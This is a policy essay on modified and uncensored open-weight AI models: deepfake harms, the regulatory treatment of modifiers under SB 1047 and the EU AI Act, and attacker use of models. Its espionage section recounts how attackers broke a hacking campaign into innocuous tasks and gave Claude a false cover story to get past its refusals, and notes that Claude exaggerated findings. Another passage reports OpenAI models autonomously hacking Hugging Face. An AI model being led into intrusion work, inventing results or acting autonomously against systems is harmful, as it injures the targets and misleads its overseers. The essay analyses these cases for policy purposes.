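A customer who does not want to run a model can pay someone else to do it. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes services that accept cryptocurrency, advertise low refusal rates, and promise to keep no records of requests. Many present themselves as privacy tools, and an ordinary web search will find them.

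Venice.ai, one of the more developed businesses in this market, sells access to both mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and uncensored ones. It paid a well-known hobbyist to make a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. According to Garcia and colleagues, one of Venice's uncensored models costs $0.20 per million input tokens. Other people have since made 73 copies of the commissioned model, and 77 GitHub projects use the model or Venice's service. At least one of those projects is a WormGPT clone, and the others include ordinary chatbots and coding assistants.

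Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered both. One role-play site, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found that at least a quarter of the uncensored models behind these sites were being used in breach of their licences, so a developer's licence terms evidently do little to deter such businesses.

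A company that runs a modified model for its customers could look for signs of fraud or abuse in their requests, as the developer of a closed model can, but a company that promises to keep no logs is choosing not to.

### Sexual images of real people

The censuses cover text models. Sokhansanj left out image generators, partly because they are usually smaller, which makes them easier to modify and run at home. Image generators are the clearest case of harm from modified models. A fake sexual picture of a real person violates that person's privacy as soon as it exists and can humiliate them once somebody shares it, whereas a scammer with a language model still has to find and deceive a victim.

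*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models fine-tuned to depict particular individuals. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and the rest were on Hugging Face. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions signalled that they were meant for making intimate images without consent. The models' makers often used low-rank fine-tuning, which can take as little as 15 minutes on a home computer.

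These figures count models and downloads, but investigators have also found the images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal. Its 2024 follow-up report described offenders fine-tuning models on photographs of known victims to produce new images of them.

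In June 2026, Shakeel Hashim reported in Transformer that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior American politicians. A month later, Moon (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that researchers had found that most of the site's models would generate such images without the subject's consent. This presumably describes only the image models that the researchers examined, since many of the millions of models on Hugging Face produce only text.

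### A spying campaign built around Claude

The most detailed public account of an attack using a scaffold involves a closed model. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that built its own system around Claude Code and ordinary open-source hacking tools. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

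Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Through a scaffold, they divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in mainly to approve important moves, such as going from scouting a network to breaking into it.

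Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The attackers got into a few of their targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found and invented passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outside specialists doubted parts of this account. Some, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. Without them, nobody else could confirm the story or search their own systems for the group. Others noted that the tools were familiar and that defenders already knew how to detect them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than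 everyone else.

The 80% to 90% figure is the weakest part of the report, because it depends on what one counts as work. Conventional hacking software already scans thousands of addresses without supervision, so a high share of automated steps does not necessarily mean that the model did most of the difficult ones. People chose the targets and built the scaffold, which both took skill. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and closely monitored. Still, the basic method is plausible, since splitting up a task and inventing a cover story are both known ways to get around refusals.

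Anthropic could detect the campaign because every request passed through its machines. It then closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used the same scaffold with an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have been able to detect the campaign.

### Attacks in 2026

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help contain the attack (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). This reversed the roles that people usually expect of closed and open models. Hugging Face, which profits from hosting open models, argues more generally in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they give defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers can obtain, instead of leaving those abilities to a few rich organisations.

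Microsoft attributed a break-in at the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with China, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026). The group used ARTEX, a freely available open scaffold for AI agents that test security, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, at about 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. Le Fil IA's articles are written by AI and published without a human reading them first, so these details need confirmation from Microsoft. The case is not evidence that the attackers had modified an open-weight model, because an open scaffold can also run on a closed one.

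Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, thinks open-weight models are the more urgent danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he credits CrowdStrike with documenting attackers' use of AI to write malware and the systems that control it, and Google with documenting their use of AI to write scripts in the middle of an operation. He also says attackers can use fine-tuned open-weight models to carry on long romance and investment scams with little human supervision, but he cites no documented case.

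In ChinaTalk's interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe says he expects states to train models such as GLM and Kimi further to make weapons worth billions of dollars. A state that did so would have strong reason to keep the model secret, so its victims might never learn what had attacked them. Saxe also discusses why AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s has not happened.

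### The dispute over missing attacks

GLM-5.3 is a natural test of such predictions because Anthropic had warned that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also guessed that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He would have expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert had found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by that date and thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

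Two weeks later, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws in a few days that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

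Some of Lambert's critics had objected that people worried about AI safety never predicted a true disaster. He replied by quoting Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". He also quoted Anthropic's much less definite warning that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Whether the forecasts have failed depends partly on which statement one treats as the prediction.

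Black October does not settle the matter, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and the people who disclose flaws are often defenders trying to get them fixed. It is also unclear from the number of disclosures whether the researchers used open or closed models. Lambert gives the example of a website that Epoch AI made with GLM-5.3, which could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. To cause harm, an attacker would still have to bring victims to the site and find something worth stealing.

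The usual reply to Lambert is that a model running on someone's own computer leaves no records with a provider. This is a good reason to expect few reports that name GLM-5.3, even if criminals use it every day. Investigators may sometimes recover prompts or model files from an attacker's server, but not reliably. Public case reports probably overstate the share of AI-assisted attacks that involve closed models, because providers can see those attacks.

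Missing logs hide which model an attacker used, but people would still notice a hospital turning patients away or a power grid failing. If open-weight models had caused disasters on the scale of the strongest warnings, the public would know about them. Their absence is real evidence against those warnings, at least for the first weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in fraud or ransomware, which could easily go unnoticed among the attacks that happen anyway.

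Lambert also wrote less than six weeks after the release of the weights. Even with complete logs, Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the 2025 campaign. Criminals need time to build scaffolds around a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Waiting longer would help, but it would not fully separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from other causes, because closed models and defenders' tools are improving at the same time.

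## California's SB 1047: the original developer answers for small modifications

In February 2024, before most of these experiments and attacks had taken place, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the developer of a very large model responsible for most altered copies of it. Anyone who modified the model would have become responsible instead only if the modification was itself an enormous training run. Both houses passed the final version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

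### Covered models and derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

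Few models came close to the first threshold. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than half the threshold.

Most of the bill's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", of which there were four kinds.

| Kind of derivative | Example |
|---|---|
| An unmodified copy of a covered model | A downloaded copy of the weights |
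| A copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning | A copy that someone has abliterated |
| A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million | A large training run on specialist data |
| A copy combined with other software | An agent built with a scaffold |

SB 1047 counted scaffolds as post-training modifications, and its definition of the term also mentioned giving a model access to tools or data. But building a scaffold could not make someone a "developer" with duties under the bill, because only training and fine-tuning did that. Even if a company had spent $50 million on software around a covered model, the original developer would still have been the one responsible for the combination.

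### What the original developer owed

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish it, with redactions where necessary. The protocol had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care not to produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It also had to include tests of the model and its derivatives, and describe in detail how those tests assessed the risks of later modification. The bill listed "removing safeguards" as an example of such a modification.

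Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep detailed records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if it or a derivative still posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

Critical harm meant harm on a very large scale:

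- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a person
- other harms of comparable severity

Fake sexual images made with modified models, and most of the fraud committed with them, would not have qualified. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions did not cause or materially enable.

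Some of the developer's duties applied only to models it controlled. The developer had to be able to shut down its own copies of a model, but not copies that other people had downloaded, and it had to report safety incidents only for derivatives it controlled. Its duty of reasonable care was not limited in this way.

Under the bill, only the state's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million, plus damages. The bill voided licence terms that shifted a developer's liability to its users. Modifiers who caused harm remained subject to California's ordinary civil and criminal law.

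### Three fine-tuning runs

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model, and three other companies each fine-tune a copy. Understanding AI estimates that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024, and the table uses that price for the first and last runs.

| Fine-tuning cost | Operations | Status of the result | Who owed the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10^24 | Unclear | The original developer, as the sponsors intended |
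| $12 million | More than 3 × 10^25 | A new covered model | The modifier |
| $12 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | A derivative | The original developer |

A company that spent $1 million fine-tuning a model was not a developer and owed nothing under the bill, as the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states explicitly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer was responsible for such fine-tunes. However, the bill's wording doesn't quite achieve this. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the $1 million version was not a derivative.

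This was probably a drafting mistake. In the law firm Foley & Lardner's (2024) summary of the July version, every copy fine-tuned below the operations limit is a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The summary leaves out the fine-tuning route to becoming a covered model, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the rule. In August, legislators added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a covered model, where it protected small modifiers, and a derivative, where it had the opposite effect.

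The mistake might not have mattered much in court. The developer's tests had to cover post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning regardless of cost. A copy combined with other software was a derivative in any case, and the original model itself might have materially enabled the harm. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill liberally, in line with its purposes. Still, the literal result is strange, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing a model to additional data. Abliteration edits the weights directly, so an abliterated copy would probably have been a derivative regardless of cost, while a copy cheaply fine-tuned to the same effect might not have been.

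The company that spent $12 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made a new covered model. The company would have needed its own safety protocol before it started, and its own tests and audits afterward. The original developer's protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

At mid-2024 prices this could not have happened, because $12 million bought only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A modifier who spent that much would have made a derivative and had no duties under the bill, despite spending more than twice the estimated cost of training DeepSeek V3 from scratch. If the price of computing then fell by 60%, the same $12 million would reach the operations limit and the modifier would become responsible. Who was responsible therefore depended on the price of computing as well as on the modification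 itself.

Falling computing prices could also leave a gap in the rule. Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. A company could then fine-tune a model past the operations limit for, say, $9 million, and under the bill's literal wording the result would be neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative.

### From the spring version to August

The line between original developer and modifier moved several times in five months.

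| Version | Fine-tuning that made the modifier responsible | Standard for the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| March | No amount specified | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability |
| Early June | More than 25% of the computing used for the original model | Reasonable assurance |
| Late June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Reasonable assurance |
| August | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | Reasonable care |

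The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version of the bill. That version required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using derivatives to cause critical harm, and to impose reasonable requirements on whoever made the derivatives. The committee also understood the shutdown duty to cover all copies and derivatives on all computers, a duty that no developer could meet after publishing a model's weights.

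The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, but opposition was growing. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that startups feared companies like Meta would stop publishing their models to reduce their liability. Wiener promised changes. Mowshowitz thought the bill's biggest problem was that it set no limit on fine-tuning. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he explains that this could have made a developer liable for what was really an unrelated model that someone else had trained on top of the published weights.

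The early June version set the limit at 25% of the computing the original developer had used. Modifiers had to know the original amount to apply the limit, so the draft required developers to supply it. The draft also restricted the shutdown duty to machines controlled by the developer or a computing provider.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a fixed number of operations instead of a percentage. The two rules are nearly the same for a model trained with 10^26 operations. For one trained with 10^27, the percentage would have kept the original developer responsible for modifications more than eight times as large as the fixed number would. The committee also closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that they belong to someone else. A developer could have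 copied its own model to another machine and claimed the exemption.

The committee had doubts about its own limit. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The training estimate is 65 million times the fine-tuning figure. The committee concluded that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning up to the limit, and its solution was to let regulators adjust the limit from 2027.

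Adjusting the limit would not have solved the problem. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that a limit low enough to make those modifiers responsible would also have turned hobbyists and small shops into regulated developers. The August amendments instead protected small modifiers permanently. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explains that no agency could lower the $10 million minimum, so people who did smaller fine-tuning runs would never have to worry about new obligations. He adds that modifiers had to count only their own fine-tuning, since they might not know how much a model had received before they downloaded it.

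The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", partly because developers cannot foresee every harm. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had asked for many of the changes.

### Can anyone answer for every later use?

On 8 August, a week before those amendments, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener on behalf of open-source developers. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to requiring developers to identify tests that would provide reasonable assurance about derivatives. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm.

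The word processor comparison is a weak objection to the bill's final text. A kidnapper can write a ransom note by hand, so the software has not materially enabled the crime, and one ransom note is not a critical harm. Calvin similarly argues that the original developer of a modified model did not materially enable the harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. According to the sponsors' summary, judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway.

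To hold a developer liable when somebody misused its model, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had violated the final bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and Mowshowitz points out that it involves weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefit. A developer that tested seriously for foreseeable modifications and acted on the results would have had a good defence, even if its model later contributed to a disaster.

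Understanding AI's version of the objection is harder to answer. Meta can foresee that people will fine-tune away its models' refusals, but it can't prevent it. If a model would be dangerous without its refusals, the only reasonable precaution may be to keep the weights private. The article compares this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb. According to the article, it is also hard to predict whether a court would weigh the models' benefits to defenders against the harm from a major cyberattack, and cautious corporate lawyers would advise against release whenever the law is unclear.

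Mowshowitz accepts that the bill might stop some releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI. He also argues that a developer who negligently enabled a catastrophe could face ruinous lawsuits under existing law. If so, the bill would have added less new liability than its critics feared, though it would have let the Attorney General sue and use the developer's published safety protocol as evidence.

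Later experiments strengthen the objection in one respect. None of the ten defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood tampering, so a developer of open weights still has no reliable safeguard to install. House Science Committee Democrats had warned the Assembly's speaker that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the necessary standards and tests were underdeveloped. This is a good reason not to demand a guarantee but a weaker reason not to require care, because a developer can test how its model behaves with refusals removed even if it cannot make the refusals permanent.

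People still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before publishing it becomes unreasonable. The bill told courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of "comparably powerful models". A court might have expected very little of Meta if it compared the company with other open-weight developers, but a comparison with OpenAI might have led it to expect monitoring that is impossible for published weights.

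### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill might hold back useful innovation. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

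The argument about smaller models, which industry groups had made to the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring, is partly right. A model that cost as little to train as DeepSeek V3 would have been exempt however capable it was, and so would every modified version of it. As computing became cheaper and training more efficient, developers could have trained increasingly capable models without crossing the bill's $100 million threshold. Image generators that people fine-tune at home have also caused serious harm to individuals, though not on the scale that the bill addressed.

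But size still matters when other things are equal. In FAR.AI's experiments, the larger Llama models knew much more about hazardous biology than the smaller ones. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss specialised training in hacking, its scores hardly improved. The evidence gives more support to Newsom's worry about much cheaper models catching up with last year's frontier than to a worry about small specialised models overtaking the current one.

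Newsom did not propose a different threshold, and lowering the existing one would have extended the bill to smaller developers, whom Wiener had spent months trying to reassure. Newsom's other complaint implied regulating AI by how it is used. That would place more responsibility on modifiers and the companies that deploy their products, because they choose where the models are used.

Wiener responded that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. The California State Senate says Newsom convened a group of experts to study frontier models. California adopted Wiener's later bill, SB 53, in 2025.

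### Which findings the bill anticipated

SB 1047 rested on the correct assumption that people would remove safeguards, and it required developers to prepare for this. The March version was especially clear, since it counted a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss a year after the bill passed. The final text was looser and let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate" in their tests. A developer of open weights would have struggled to justify relying on refusals that anyone could remove for at most a few thousand dollars.

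The bill also rightly covered scaffolds. It required the developer to reassess its model's capabilities and safeguards every year, which would have helped the developer notice when better scaffolds made an old model more dangerous. The developer could then have restricted access to a closed model, but if it had published the weights, it could have done little more than warn people.

The bill dealt less well with abilities that a modifier adds. Z.ai's own further training made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. If an outsider achieved something similar on a covered model for less than $10 million, the original developer could not have found the new ability before release, because it did not yet exist. The outsider could have tested for it, but the bill would not have required it.

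Accidental damage raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since only the company that fine-tunes the model has the data that causes the damage. The bill's drafters exempted such companies to avoid burdening small businesses with audits and safety protocols. A lighter duty, such as running a basic safety test after fine-tuning and before offering the model to customers, would have cost much less, but the bill had no option between the full set of duties and none.

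## The EU AI Act: when a modifier becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider", the party that places an AI system or model on the market. A modifier can become the provider under either of two rules, one covering a "substantial modification" and the other a "significant change". People often confuse the two rules because these terms are so similar.

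| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Software that ranks job applicants | The language model behind a chatbot |
| Test | Substantial modification, or a new high-risk purpose | Significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk |
| Where the test comes from | Articles 3(23) and 25 of the Act | Commission guidelines, which are not binding |
| Main measure | Effect on compliance and purpose | Computing used for the modification |
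| Can a scaffold trigger it? | Yes | Not by the computing measure |
| When the duties apply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

### Changes to a high-risk system

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its purpose appears on a list in the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

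Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 25, anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk also becomes its provider.

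*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and writes a program that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Its program is a simple scaffold that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the high-risk rule can apply to a modification that involves no training. (CERRE's members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that gave the paper support or input.)

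Other cases are less clear. Suppose the same company gives the chatbot to all its staff as a general assistant, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If that were enough to trigger Article 25, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk systems. An AI agent might also start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, without anyone deciding to use it for recruitment. CERRE thinks Article 25 fits that case poorly, because the article assumes a person chose the purpose.

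For systems that are already high-risk, the original assessment helps determine which later changes count as substantial modifications. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys software for screening applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. Retraining the software on the past year's applications or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist would be less clear cases. A provider can keep such changes outside the rule by describing them in its original assessment, so it partly decides how much work its customers will face later.

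Another difficulty is that updating one system can affect others that use its output. In a hospital, one program might estimate each patient's surgical risk and pass the score to another that decides when to alert the ward. If the maker of the first program updates it according to a plan declared in advance, the update does not count as substantial. But the alert program now receives different scores from those it was tested with, and may miss a patient who is getting worse.

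The original provider of a modified system must still give the new provider the information and technical access needed for the assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that this includes known limitations and failure modes where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The modifier does not seem to have any direct duty to tell the original provider about the change.

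*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could try to avoid becoming a provider by adjusting a model's behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning, then arguing that it had not really changed the system, even if the effect was the same. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggested that they discuss fine-tuning, agent scaffolds and changes to filters as possible substantial modifications. It also raised the idea of checking periodically whether many small updates had added up to a substantial one.

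### The one-third test for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These rules apply whatever people use the models for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties.

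The Act says that people may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but not how much fine-tuning this takes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the uncertainty partly to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model. The Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025 to settle such points. Under them, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is

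M > C / 3

where M is the training compute used for the modification and C is the training compute of the original model. Put another way, the modifier becomes the provider if it contributed more than a quarter of the combined total.

Modifiers often don't know C, because many developers don't publish it. If a modifier can't be expected to know C and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces C / 3:

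- one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model poses systemic risk
- one-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for other general-purpose models

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main test. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the main test sets the limit at 3.3 × 10^25, but for a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a tenth of that. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore lower the limit for companies that build on its model. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 avoided this problem by requiring the developer to disclose the figure.

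The European Commission prefers a ratio to a fixed number because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. When someone fine-tunes a model, the number of parameters is the same as before, so it cancels out:

M / C ≈ (data used for the modification) / (data used for the original)

The test is therefore roughly whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much data as its developer did. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 1.8 trillion more to cross that threshold. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would allow far more additional data for a small model than for a large one.

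### Who counts as the modifier

The test applies only to outsiders. If the original developer, or someone acting on its behalf, trains a model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would count as a single model because Z.ai did all the training. The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks throughout its life, so it would have to assess a jump in hacking ability like GLM-5.3's even if the model didn't count as new. If an outside company had done the same training on GLM-5.2, whether it became a provider would have depended on how much computing it used.

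Fine-tuning services make it less clear who modified the model, because the developer runs the training on the customer's behalf. A footnote in the guidelines says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service might therefore not count as the modifier, in which case the developer would remain responsible for the result.

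An outsider can also become the provider without changing the model. Suppose an American developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, but a European company builds the model into a product anyway. The company becomes the provider of the whole model as soon as it puts the product on the EU market.

### What the new provider owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on the ordinary duties of a provider, but most of them cover only what it changed. It must document the modification for the authorities and for companies that want to build on the modified model. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, both covering only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open licence may be exempt from the documentation and representative requirements,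 but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

These limits resemble the lighter duties that SB 1047 lacked, but they concern paperwork more than safety. They do not require anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model to check whether the added training weakened the model's refusals.

The new provider's duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Act then presumes that the modified model does too, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, which makes sense because the danger depends on how the new training interacts with what the model could already do.

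To stay out of the systemic-risk category, the new provider can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The European Commission won't accept the argument that refusals or filters keep those capabilities in check, which is sensible because people can easily remove refusals.

Companies that modify a model for purely internal use are mostly exempt. But as CERRE explains, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, or internal uses that are essential to providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights. A company could therefore lose the exemption without noticing if a back-office tool gradually becomes essential to what it sells.

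### A worked example

Anthropic's researchers estimated that a practised team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals in about 600 GPU hours. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, which is about the top speed of an Nvidia H100 and more than it usually manages. The job then takes at most

600 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

If GLM-5.3 poses systemic risk and the team doesn't know how much computing went into training the model, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team used about 1/1,500 of that. At the same speed, reaching the limit would take more than 900,000 GPU hours and cost about $1.9 million at $2 an hour.

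The result hardly depends on the assumptions. The researchers' first attempt took 2,200 hours, still only about 1/400 of the limit. If GLM-5.3 were not a systemic-risk model, the lower fallback limit would apply, and the 600-hour job would be 1/15 of that limit. The team could also argue that its true figure is close to zero, because abliteration involves no training.

By contrast, suppose a software company builds a coding assistant on an open-weight model that was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, half the original amount, so it becomes a provider. If it had added only 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the original, it would not have become one.

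| Modification | Operations used | Limit | Becomes the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals (practised team) | At most 2.2 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals (first attempt) | At most 7.9 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Coding assistant, lighter training | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Coding assistant, heavier training | 2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

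The software company has to document its work, even though its assistant may be no more dangerous than the model it started from and may refuse harmful requests just as often. The team that removed GLM-5.3's refusals has no obligations as a provider.

### The case for measuring compute

The Commission can reasonably defend using training compute as its measure, because a company can usually estimate it before training starts, without testing the model or hiring a lawyer to decide whether a change is significant. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now and says it will keep looking for others that small companies could use easily.

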